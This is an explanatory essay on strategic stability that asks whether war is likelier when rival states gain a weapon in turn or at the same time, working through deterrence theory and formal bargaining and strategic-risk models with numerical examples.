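# Strategic stability when many actors gain power at the same time

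## What are strategic stability and simultaneous empowerment?

Strategic stability is a condition in which no armed actor has a strong incentive to attack first or to race for new arms. The idea developed in the late 1950s, when American strategists asked whether two hostile powers with nuclear weapons would refrain from attacking each other. Analysts have since applied it to cyber weapons, artificial intelligence and other technologies with military uses. The classic work concerned two rivals that were already armed, and what happens while actors are still acquiring arms is a separate question.

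Usually one state builds a new weapon first and its rivals later copy, buy or steal it, a spread that scholars call diffusion. This is sequential empowerment, in which the same actors gain the same capability one after another, so some hold it before others do. Simultaneous empowerment means that several actors gain a capability at the same time, whether or not they gain equally from it. For example, a supplier might arm both sides of a dispute in the same month, or an inventor might publish a design that anyone can build. It is not obvious which order is safer. When everyone gains at once, no actor has to watch a rival pull ahead, but all of them are new to living with the weapon.

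### Deterrence and the second strike

Peace between armed rivals rests partly on deterrence, which *Deterrence theory* (2010), a review of the field, defines as using a threat to persuade another party not to change the status quo. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by placing enough troops at the border that an invader expects to lose. Deterrence by punishment threatens severe retaliation, such as a nuclear strike on the invader's cities, even if the defender cannot hold the border. Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, reports that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An aggressor can see the troops, but may doubt that the defender would carry out a punishment that risks further escalation.

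Punishment also requires forces that survive the attack. Freedman recounts in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021) that analysts at RAND, an American research institute, showed in the mid-1950s that a well-designed first strike against an opponent's nuclear weapons might leave the opponent unable to retaliate. The remedy was a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker.

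Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, explained why this is harder than it sounds. A journalist had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were in very strong shelters at ten separate places, any given one would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack. A retaliatory force has to clear six hurdles, and failure at any one is enough to defeat it. Its owner must be able to afford it and run it safely in peacetime. It must survive the attack, its commanders must be able to decide on a reply and send the order, and the weapons must then reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Two states with identical arsenals can therefore differ greatly in their ability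 to retaliate, and matching a rival weapon for weapon may bring little safety. Between the superpowers, missile-carrying submarines eventually shifted the advantage towards the second strike, because an attacker could rarely find them.

### Crisis stability, arms race stability and a disputed term

Writers usually divide strategic stability into two parts. Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to strike first in a crisis, and arms race stability is the absence of incentives to build up forces in the years before one.

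The best-known account of crisis stability comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. He imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, yet either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side took account of the other's fear, even when both sides were rational and understood their predicament. The fear comes from a first-strike advantage, which is how much better off a side is if it attacks first than if it is attacked first, and without that advantage neither side loses anything by waiting.

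Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that the two parts are one phenomenon at different speeds. A state that fears a nuclear attack in some future crisis can fire its weapons within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. On 18 October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he thought an attack was imminent. The same fear helped persuade the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba after he learned, early in 1962, that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer.

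Strategic stability has no agreed definition. Acton cites Edward Warner, an American arms control official, who found three uses of the term: the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force; the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers; and, most broadly, a world in which states live in harmony. The United States and the Soviet Union stayed close to the first sense in their joint statement of 1 June 1990, where they promised to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable and remove incentives for a nuclear first strike (George Bush Presidential Library 1990). According to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), this was the first time the two governments agreed on a use of the term. Acton reports that many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as essential to strategic stability, and so doubt that it applies between unequal powers.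 He prefers a definition narrower than any of these, which counts only changes in forces that a state makes for fear that its adversary might use nuclear weapons first. The ordinary sense, in which no one has an incentive to strike first or to build up forces, is more useful for comparing the orders in which actors might gain power, because it extends to weapons other than nuclear ones and to more than two actors.

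A more basic objection is that weapons may not matter this much. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), an essay on Schelling's legacy, finds little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or runaway escalation have been the main causes of modern wars. The most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century was between the British and French navies, and the two countries never came close to war. Acton replies that defenders of strategic stability never claimed otherwise. Politics brings states to the brink, and once they are there, it is better that none feels pressed to shoot first. That seems right, and it suggests that the order of arrival may raise or lower the pressure on rivals who already have something to fight about, but is unlikely to set friends against each other.

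### An equilibrium in one example

Much of the theory uses equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. *Deterrence theory* illustrates this with a game between a Challenger and a Defender. The Challenger decides whether to attack, and if it does, the Defender decides whether to concede or fight.

If Challenger and Defender both consider war the worst outcome, there is an equilibrium in which Challenger attacks and Defender concedes. Defender does better to concede than to fight, and Challenger, expecting this, does better to attack than to wait. There is also an equilibrium in which Defender threatens to fight and Challenger does not attack, but the threat is a bluff, because Defender would concede if attacked. If Defender instead prefers fighting to conceding, the threat becomes credible. A Challenger that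 prefers peace to war then does not attack, so peace is the only equilibrium outcome.

A new weapon can change these preferences. If Defender gets it, Defender may come to prefer fighting to conceding, which helps keep the peace. But Challenger, with the same weapon, may expect so quick a victory that it prefers war to waiting, and it will then attack however firm Defender is. If both get the weapon at the same time, both changes may occur. Which one prevails depends a good deal on the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully.

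### Preventive war and preemptive attack

Preemption and prevention are two easily confused motives for striking first. A preemptive attacker expects to be attacked very soon, while a state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) separates them by what the attacker wants: the preemptor would rather have no war but sees no choice, while the preventer wants war now because it expects a later war to come on worse terms. Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive in this sense, as was the reasoning of German military leaders in 1914, who feared that by 1917 they might be unable to win a two-front war against Russia and France. Preventive war stems from what theorists call the commitment problem, in which an actor that will grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

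The distinction matters here because sequential and simultaneous arrival seem to create different motives for attack. When rivals get a weapon one after another, those who already have it can see the others catching up and may be tempted to stop them. When all rivals get it at once, none has that opportunity. But if the weapon gives an advantage to whoever fires first, they all gain a motive for preemptive attack at the same time.

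Neither motive makes war certain. Levy could think of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons.

### What "everyone gains at once" runs together

A fair comparison holds almost everything fixed, so that the same actors end with the same capability and only the timing differs. Suppose five states all have a certain missile by year ten. We would then compare the likelihood of war, during those years and afterwards, if they received it together and if they received it at two-year intervals. Comparing five armed states with one addresses whether the weapon should spread at all, and a good argument against its spread is not necessarily an argument against all five states getting it at once.

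Even so, the phrase "everyone gains at once" covers five separate matters, and real cases differ on all of them.

The gap in time is how long passes between the first actor gaining power and the last. A ten-year lead leaves plenty of time to plan a war, while a ten-day lead leaves hardly any. But Levy points out that a rapid shift in power also makes force more likely, because the declining side has less time to arm, find allies or come to terms.

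A state also has a stronger reason to fight now when it expects a larger shift in power, though Levy adds that a limited shift can be enough if it takes a rival across a threshold such as acquiring nuclear weapons.

Actors can gain power at the same time without gaining it equally. This matters because states' motives for preventive action depend on relative power. If one state gains twice as much from a new weapon as its neighbour does, the neighbour becomes relatively weaker, even if both received the weapon at the same time.

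It also matters whether anyone foresaw the gain. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy argued that the preventive motive depends on how fast leaders think their state is declining, how far behind they think it will fall, and how likely they think a later war is. A change can therefore provoke a war before it happens only if someone expects it, for example because it was announced.

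Finally, the number of actors who receive the capability matters. Levy expects preventive war to be less likely among several great powers than between two, because a declining state has more potential allies and an attacker that exhausts itself is vulnerable to those that stayed out. This argument covers only the preventive motive, and more armed actors may bring other dangers.

### Five states and one gift

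Suppose five states that distrust one another each receive twenty missiles of the same type on the same morning. A single missile can destroy a base or halt a column of tanks.

| State | Its situation | What the missiles do for it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Puts its missiles on submarines | It can reach every other state and can retaliate after any attack |
| B | Keeps its missiles at two known bases | It can strike, but two hits disarm it |
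| C | Hides its missiles, but only one known headquarters can order their use | It can strike, but one hit may prevent any reply |
| D | Hides its missiles on an island out of range of the others | It can hit nobody's territory, while A's submarines can now hit it |
| E | Hides its missiles and has several headquarters; its tanks used to dominate B and C | It can retaliate, but its tanks no longer frighten B and C |

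A and E have little to gain from a surprise attack on each other, since either could retaliate. B and C could each gain by striking first, because C can disarm B with two missiles and B can keep C from responding with one. Even if neither wants a war, in a crisis each knows that whoever fires first may escape retaliation, and that the other knows it too. D is worse off than before, although it received exactly what A received.

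E now has a secure means of retaliation but has still lost power over its neighbours. If E had learned of the gift a year ahead, it would have had a preventive motive against B and C, even though no state would have received anything before the others. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* gives a similar levelling effect as one reason the United States resisted the spread of nuclear weapons, which let states with far weaker economies and armies limit what Washington could do. Simultaneous arrival therefore removes the preventive motive that comes from a head start, but not the one that comes from unequal effects, at least when the losers can see the change coming.

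### Which evidence can make the comparison

Formal models come closest to making this comparison, because a theorist can change the order in which actors gain power and hold everything else constant. But the actors are imaginary, and the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Historical cases involve real governments, but the time between their gains, the size and equality of those gains, the governments' foresight and the number of governments all vary together, so it is hard to attribute peace or war to any one of these factors.

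Statistical studies cover many more cases, but most of the literature on preventive war concerns pairs of states. These studies also tend to measure power in ways that suit gradual change. Levy warns that the standard indicators, which count things like soldiers, industry and population, miss sudden jumps in strength from arms sales or technical breakthroughs. Researchers studying simultaneous empowerment would want to measure those jumps. In laboratory games, experimenters can assign advantages at random and watch what volunteers do, but the stakes are tiny compared with those of a war. Staggered releases of advanced AI models provide real variation in how long some users have access before others, but the record is short and most of the recipients are not armed states.

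Few studies test simultaneity directly. Most vary only one component of it, such as the size of a shift in power or the number of rivals, so comparing the two orders requires combining findings from research designed to answer other questions.

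## Is war likelier when rivals acquire a weapon in turn or together?

War is costly for both sides, so anyone who thinks a new weapon causes war has to explain why the rivals do not settle instead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. Suppose two states dispute a territory, the stronger would win a war over it with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. War is worth 0.5 to the stronger state and 0.3 to the weaker one, so any division that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. If one side's chance of winning were higher, the range of acceptable deals would move but not disappear. In this kind of model, a weak state has reason to accept a poor deal, so weakness alone does not lead to war.

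### Why a shift in power can defeat bargaining

The commitment problem arises when the balance of power is about to change. The declining state can get good terms now and expects worse ones later. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it would gladly promise to keep offering good terms. But once it is strong, it will gain by demanding more, and no authority above the two states can hold it to its promise. The rising state can therefore credibly offer only what it can hand over today, plus the terms its rival could still insist on after the shift. If the declining state values that offer less than a war now, it attacks.

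Fearon expresses this as a formula. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its chance from the next period onwards, and c the cost of war to the declining state. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a gain that comes one period later, so a δ of 0.9 means that each period of waiting takes a tenth off. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here both states understand each other perfectly and agree on who would win. The declining state fights because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon's example is 1914, when a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans without ever invading Austria-Hungary or Germany. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war,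 but not that it caused the war by itself.

Under the formula, a small shift in power is enough to cause war. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the declining state loses a full period's benefits by fighting, it will fight when the other side's chance of winning is set to rise from 0.4 to 0.46, because the loss occurs once and the winnings last for ever. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), which builds on a model from 1999, assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are dividing. A patient state then fights only if the shift in the probability of victory, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the shift has to exceed 0.25. Powell concludes more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts within a single period by more than the states would save by not fighting. Treating the destruction as permanent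 seems more sensible, and it implies that only large and rapid shifts are dangerous.

### The Bas and Coe model

In the models above, one side is certain to rise and the other to fall. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) left the arrival of a weapon to chance and allowed either state to get it first, or both to get it together. Their model therefore comes unusually close to directly comparing acquisition in turn with acquisition together.

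Two states, A and B, divide a stake worth 1 in each of an endless series of periods. Each period, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it, refuses it peacefully or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake permanently, and both sides bear the costs of the war in that period and every later one. If there is no war, either state may get the weapon by chance before the next period.

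| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₀₀ | A's chance of winning a war when neither side has the weapon |
| p₁₀ | A's chance when only A has it |
| p₀₁ | A's chance when only B has it |
| p₁₁ | A's chance when both have it |
| λA, λB | The chance per period that A, or B, gets the weapon while neither has it |
| λAB | The chance per period that B gets it once A has it (λBA is the reverse) |
| cA, cB | The cost of war to A and to B, per period |
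| δ | The discount factor |

Each state is strongest when it alone has the weapon and weakest when only its rival does. The balance of power can also differ between when both have it and when neither does. For example, a large conventional army may be less of an advantage once both sides have nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe also assume that a state is at least as likely to get the weapon after its rival has it as before, since it then knows that the weapon is feasible and can try to steal the design.

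They solve the model backwards, starting from the situation in which both states are armed. Nothing more can change at that point, so neither side fears a future decline, and both know what a war would bring. The two states therefore settle. If A's share already lies between p₁₁ − cA and p₁₁ + cB, it stays where it is. Otherwise, the states adjust it once, to the nearer end of that range. For example, with p₁₁ at 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each, if A held 0.75 of the stake, its share falls to 0.6. B then has nothing to gain from a war, and there is peace from then on.

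### When only one side has the weapon

Now suppose that A has the weapon and B does not. B can offer A the entire stake for as long as B remains unarmed, but it cannot promise to go on doing so afterwards. Bas and Coe's Proposition 2 states that A attacks if

p₁₀ − cA + [δ/(1 − δ)] λAB (p₁₀ − p₁₁) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)] λAB (cA + cB)

The left side grows with A's present strength and with the loss it expects when B catches up. On the right side, the 1 is the whole stake, the most B can give A today, and the rest is what both sides save by not fighting once B is armed. Bas and Coe list eight sets of example values, all with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes δ/(1 − δ) equal to 9, and war costs of 0.1 for each side.

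| | Case 1 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of victory while only A is armed (p₁₀) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| A's chance once both are armed (p₁₁) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance per period that B catches up (λAB) | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Left side | 0.65 + 9 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.21 | 0.8 + 9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.52 |
| Right side | 1 + 9 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.45 | 1 + 9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.36 |
| Outcome | Peace | War |

At this discount factor, holding the whole stake forever is worth 10. In case 4, attacking is worth 8 to A, while the best peace B can offer is worth about 7.4. In case 1, attacking is worth 6.5 and the best peace is worth about 7.2.

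A large shift leads to war only if A expects it soon. In case 4, A would stay at peace if B's chance of catching up were below about 0.11 per period, which is an average wait of nine periods or more. Case 1 would turn into a war if B's chance rose above about 0.78. Bas and Coe do not give these thresholds, but they follow from the condition. So when rivals arm in turn, the danger of war grows as the expected gap between them shrinks, unless the gap is so short that B gets the weapon before A can attack. Bas and Coe mention this possibility but set it aside by assuming that A can always move in time. It might be the normal case for weapons that spread within days or weeks.

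A state's chance of acquiring a weapon usually improves as its programme advances. Bas and Coe show that a rival's case for attacking then strengthens over time, so the rival may do best to put off war and its losses until the programme is close to success. If the rival waits, the programme may succeed early, and Bas and Coe use this risk to explain why the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without a war.

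### When neither side has it yet

A state can also look ahead from the period before anyone is armed. Bas and Coe measure what A expects to gain or lose in the next period with the expected shift in the balance of power:

Δp = λA(1 − λB)(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (1 − λA)λB(p₀₁ − p₀₀) + λAλB(p₁₁ − p₀₀)

The first term covers the chance that only A gets the weapon, the second the chance that only B does, and the third the chance that they get it simultaneously. If Δp is zero, the future favours neither side. If it is negative, A expects to decline, and by Proposition 5 war then occurs if and only if

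p₀₀ − cA − [δ/(1 − δ)] Δp > 1 + δS

Here S is A's expected surplus, or how much better off A expects to be in the later peace than in a war. If A expects whoever gets the weapon first to start a war, S is small and A has less reason to wait. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears only a bad peace, but when either side could pull ahead, fear of a later war is also a rational motive for fighting now.

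War can come before anyone has the weapon, even if a monopoly by either side would have been peaceful. In Bas and Coe's case 8, rival A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but rival B has a 25% chance of getting the weapon in the next period and A only 1%. So A attacks at once, although neither side would have found war worthwhile after getting the weapon. Bas and Coe interpret the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt partly in this way, though historians dispute the evidence.

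### What changes when the weapon arrives for both

Bas and Coe treat the two states' chances of getting the weapon as independent, so joint arrival is usually rare in their examples. In case 4, each side has a 10% chance per period while neither is armed. The chance that exactly one of them gets the weapon in a given period is 18%, and the chance that both do is 1%. War follows if one side gets it first, so the states avoid war only if they get it in the same period, which happens in one arrival in nineteen. If a supplier instead delivers the weapon to both at once, the balance is 0.5 before and after, neither side has a monopoly to defend, and there is no war. With the same states, weapon and final balance, changing only the order of arrival cuts the probability of war from about 95% to zero, which is about as strong an argument for simultaneous empowerment as a model can provide.

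But the states in case 4 start out as equals. Suppose instead that A is the stronger side today, that both states are certain to get the weapon in the next period, and that it will make them equal. Bas and Coe do not work through this case, so what follows is a new calculation with their formula. Both λA and λB are 1, so only the third term of Δp is left, and it equals 0.5 − p₀₀. A's surplus once both are armed is (cA + cB)/(1 − δ), which is 0.2/0.1 = 2. With costs and discounting as before, Proposition 5 becomes

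p₀₀ − 0.1 + 9(p₀₀ − 0.5) > 1 + 0.9 × 2

which simplifies to 10p₀₀ > 7.4. A attacks beforehand if its present chance of victory is greater than 0.74.

At exactly 0.74, war is worth (0.74 − 0.1)/0.1 = 6.4 to A. If A waits, it can get at most the whole stake now, worth 1, and a share of 0.6 forever after, worth 5.4 today. The total is also 6.4, so A is indifferent, and any stronger A prefers to fight.

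A is in the position of state E in the five-state example, which had a motive for war even though no rival got the missiles first. The danger is as great as the one a monopoly creates. If A already had the weapon and B were certain to get it in the next period, Proposition 2 would also give a threshold of 0.74. A's motive depends only on how much of its advantage it is about to lose, whether that advantage comes from a monopoly on the new weapon or from its old tanks.

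Several things raise the threshold for attack. If war costs each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, A attacks only if its chance of winning is above 0.93. A supplier might also compensate the formerly stronger side by giving it somewhat more. An A that now wins with probability 0.8 would stay at peace if the joint arrival left its chance at about 0.57 rather than 0.5. Delivering in instalments can also help. If the first delivery lowers A's chance from 0.8 to 0.65 and the second to 0.5, A still attacks when the two come one period apart, but not when they are at least two periods apart. This fits Bas and Coe's advice that powers supplying arms should change the flow slowly and, where the other side also has a patron, match that patron's deliveries closely.

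A long warning does not by itself prevent war. If everyone knows the weapons will arrive in ten periods, A, if it is strong enough, does better to enjoy nine more periods of favourable terms and attack in the last one. This result is probably too pessimistic, because the model leaves out the allies and arms A could acquire in the meantime.

### Why surprise weakens the motive

Bas and Coe argue that states have little reason for preventive war when they do not know what the next military technology will be. Most new technologies change the balance between two rivals only modestly, and the expected shift is close to zero. The dangerous periods come when states already know what the next weapon is and have seen what it does, for instance when a weapon developed by the great powers is about to reach a new region.

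Uncertainty about when a weapon will arrive makes war less likely, even when the weapon's effects are known, because A never reaches a period that it knows is its last chance to attack before the weapon arrives. Suppose again that both rivals acquire the weapon together and it makes them equally strong, but that this has a 10% chance of happening in each period instead of being certain in the next one. A then attacks only if its present chance of victory is above 0.91, compared with 0.74 when arrival is certain.

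Arrival in turn can be safer when the stronger rival is sure to get the weapon first and the weaker one is likely to take a long time to catch up. Suppose A's chance of victory is 0.8, A is certain to get the weapon in the next period, which raises its chance to 0.85, and B then has a 10% chance per period of catching up and making the two equal. The left side of the condition in Proposition 2 is then 1.065 and the right side is 1.18, so A does not attack. If both were certain to get the weapon in the next period, A would attack first, since 0.8 is above 0.74. In the first case A does not attack because it is likely to lose its lead slowly, and a joint arrival with the same 10% chance per period would be just as peaceful. In the model, joint arrival is safer between equals, but between unequal rivals the safer order depends largely on how suddenly and how predictably the stronger one loses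 its lead.

An unforeseen joint arrival looks safest in this model, since it gives neither side a reason to attack beforehand and leads straight to both being armed and at peace. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that both sides know p₁₁. With war costs of 0.1 each, a settlement exists as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning total no more than 1.2. If A puts its chance at 0.65 and B puts its own at 0.6, A demands at least 0.55 of the stake and B at least 0.5. Together these demands exceed the whole stake, so there is no deal.

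In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not prove this to the Russians without giving away its plans. A weapon that nobody has yet used in war seems likely to produce such disagreements. When rivals arm in turn, the later ones can at least see what the weapon does for the first. When rivals acquire it together by surprise, they may therefore lose the preventive motive but become more likely to miscalculate.

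### How much depends on the assumptions

Bas and Coe assume that neither state can influence whether the weapon arrives. They argue that the weapon costs little compared with what it brings, so both sides always want it, and that neither can watch the other closely enough to enforce an agreement not to acquire it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argues that states often can negotiate over the sources of their strength, and shows that in a simple model war never occurs if they do. The rising state gives up enough of its future power to make its promises credible. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for instance, the United States, whose fleet was growing fastest, agreed to limits and scrapped ships it was still building. Chadefaux also lists exceptions. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, come only in large steps, so a state cannot give up part of one. Negotiations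 can also fail when a third state joins them, a possibility that Bas and Coe's two-state model leaves out.

The two positions seem compatible. States may bargain away a dangerous shift in power where inspectors can count ships, but Bas and Coe's assumption is closer to the truth where a weapon is small, cheap or easy to copy. The second case applies when rivals acquire a weapon together through a published design, because B has nothing it could credibly hand over once anyone can get the design.

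*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that chooses whether to invest in arms. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

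This seems to contradict Bas and Coe, who find that secrecy lowers the risk of war, but they mean a different kind of secrecy from Debs and Monteiro. In Bas and Coe's model, the rival knows that the programme exists but not how far it has got, whereas Debs and Monteiro's rival does not know whether there is a programme at all. If Bas and Coe's rival could watch every step, it would attack just before the programme succeeded, but when it sees little, it is never sure that success is near. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) presents a later model in which one state can choose to invest while the other observes its efforts and progress imperfectly. The observer waits until success seems imminent, and the possible results include surprise acquisition, crises over suspected progress and perhaps preventive wars launched by mistake.

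Hidden arming is mostly a reason to expect war to be likelier when rivals acquire a weapon in turn. States that develop a weapon separately can each hide their own programme and suspect the other's. They have much less to suspect if the weapon is openly delivered to both. But open delivery also removes the deterrent that keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's transparent case, because A's threat to attack B doesn't stop an outside inventor from publishing.

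States may also choose to arm together. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. Equal states build at the same pace until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms, they stop at three units each. If it needs only 1.1 times, they stop at eleven. In a richer version, they may fight at the outset if the build-up would cost more than it is worth. If one state can build faster than the other, a race that began peacefully can end in war. This supports the idea that gaining power together is safest when the gains are equal and come in small steps.

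In Bas and Coe's model, war ends the game and leaves one side holding everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that explanations of war based on the commitment problem do not show how fighting solves that problem, unless one side destroys the other. Bas and Coe consider limited attacks, such as an air strike on a weapons programme, and argue that these would occur for the same reasons as full wars. That is plausible when B is building the weapon itself. But if the weapon comes from an outside supplier or a public design, striking B's laboratories will not stop it from arriving, and A would have to conquer B or keep it disarmed indefinitely. Such a war would bring far greater losses than an air strike, and the 0.74 threshold rises quickly as losses grow. An equalising joint arrival could therefore provoke a war in principle, but the danger is probably smaller than the calculation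 suggests.

With many weapons, a side's chance of winning depends on who attacks first. Joint acquisition looks safe mainly because of the assumption that it doesn't. Fearon (1995) shows that if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division can hold, even if the sides are equally strong and acquire the weapon at the same time.

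## Do equal increases in destructive power deter attack or encourage it?

When two rivals gain the same destructive weapon at the same time, both have more to lose from a war, which should discourage them from starting one. But each also has more to lose if the other strikes first, which may push it to strike early. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, weigh these effects in a model of two armed groups. In each period, the groups simultaneously choose whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both stay peaceful, they receive the benefits of peace and face the same choice again. If either attacks, there is a war, and each group's payoff depends on whether it attacked, the other did, or both did.

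| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The value of lasting peace |
| F | The payoff to a group that attacks a peaceful rival |
| W | The payoff to each group if both attack at the same time |
| S | The payoff to a peaceful group that suffers a surprise attack |

V adds up all future benefits of peace, so a peace that brings 1 per period is worth 10 if the discount factor is 0.9. F is always greater than W, which is greater than S, so there is a first-strike advantage. These groups cannot bargain, unlike Bas and Coe's states.

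### Two motives for attack

If both groups know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them, peace can last as long as

F ≤ V

The predatory motive, F − V, is what a group would gain by attacking a rival that was never going to attack. This condition does not depend on W or S, because a group that expects lasting peace does not expect a surprise attack. But war is always an equilibrium too, because a group that is sure its rival will attack does better to attack as well. Its gain from doing so, W − S, is the preemptive motive.

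Chassang and Padró i Miquel then add strategic risk, the danger that two sides who both prefer peace fight because neither is sure how the other sees the situation. The benefit of peace now varies from period to period, and each group estimates it with a small error that the other cannot see. Even when the variation and the errors become tiny, peace between equally armed groups is sustainable only if

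F + (W − S) < V

To see why, suppose each group attacks whenever its estimate of the benefit of peace falls below some cut-off. As long as errors in these estimates are much smaller than the variation in the benefit itself, a group whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks its rival's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it faces about an even chance of attack. Staying peaceful is then worth (V + S)/2 and attacking is worth (F + W)/2, so the group prefers peace only if V + S is greater than F + W, the condition above. If the condition fails, a group at the cut-off attacks. Groups with slightly higher estimates then have reason to worry, and the fear spreads until even a normal period looks dangerous. Better information makes it rarer for one group to attack while the other stays peaceful, but a group at the cut-off still faces even odds of attack.

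### Whether rational rivals would really fall into this

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) looked for a similar spiral and at first did not find one. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Both sides know the chance that each will attack irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for each, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80% for each, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The chance of attack either stays where it began or jumps to certainty, rather than rising step by step as each side reacts to the other's fear.

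Schelling's players both see the same odds, but Chassang and Padró i Miquel's groups have only private estimates, which lets fear spread. Schelling's example lies exactly on the boundary of their condition for peace, since 0.5 + 0 − (−0.5) = 1. If surprise were slightly more valuable, peace would not survive strategic risk, even with almost no chance of an irrational attack.

Schelling found a spiral when he gave the players in his model imperfect warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, any of which may start a war. When one side makes its system more sensitive, the other faces a greater danger of mistaken attack and will usually make its own more sensitive too. If both sides acquired a fast new missile, both could start making their systems more sensitive at once.

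Fearon doubts that two states would go to war by mistake if their only problem were coordinating on peace, since they could talk. But a state that plans to attack also wants its rival to stay peaceful, so it would offer the same assurances as an honest one. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) cite a model by Acharya and Ramsay in which communication might not defuse tensions between rivals who have this kind of private information.

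Fearon also objects on historical grounds. In July 1914, European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they did not conclude that this alone made war unavoidable. That conclusion would have been odd, because they had been living at peace with the same weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that a familiar first-strike advantage starts wars by itself. After a sudden joint gain, however, the rivals have no record of living peacefully with the new weapon.

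Researchers also disagree about how often such tragedies happen. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, discuss a model by Andrew Kydd in which states meet only once and wars between states that both want only security make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when rivals meet repeatedly, such conflicts can be fairly common even if each side very rarely misreads the other's actions. A state may not know that its rival has mistaken a peaceful act for a hostile one, and will then misunderstand the rival's response.

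### Weak, intermediate and extreme arms

The following numbers are illustrative and assume that peace is worth 10 to each side. The last column gives the highest chance of being attacked at which a group would still rather wait than strike.

| Arms on both sides | F | W | S | F + (W − S) | Full information | Strategic risk | Highest tolerable chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | Peace can last | Peace can last | 67% |
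| Intermediate | 7 | 3 | −1 | 11 | Peace can last | War | 43% |
| Extreme | −20 | −30 | −32 | −18 | Peace can last | Peace can last | 94% |

When both sides move from weak to intermediate arms, war becomes worse for everyone, including a successful attacker. With full information, this makes peace easier to keep. But the attacker's payoff falls by only 1 while the victim's falls by 5, so the preemptive motive grows from 1 to 4, and each side becomes more afraid of waiting even though conquest is less tempting. With extreme arms, even a successful surprise attack is a disaster for the attacker, and the victim does only slightly worse than it would if both sides attacked at once.

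Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that, under fairly general assumptions, equal increases in arms can first destabilise peace and then deter attack when there is strategic risk, although they always help peace under full information. The dangerous range appears where a new type of weapon makes damage rise steeply, as when machine guns replace a tribal society's traditional weapons. A surprise attacker can use its weapons more effectively than its victim can, so as both stocks grow, the damage to the victim rises steeply before the damage to the attacker does.

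They suggest that this may explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The contrast is consistent with the model but is only weak evidence for it, because superpowers and rebel groups differ in many other ways.

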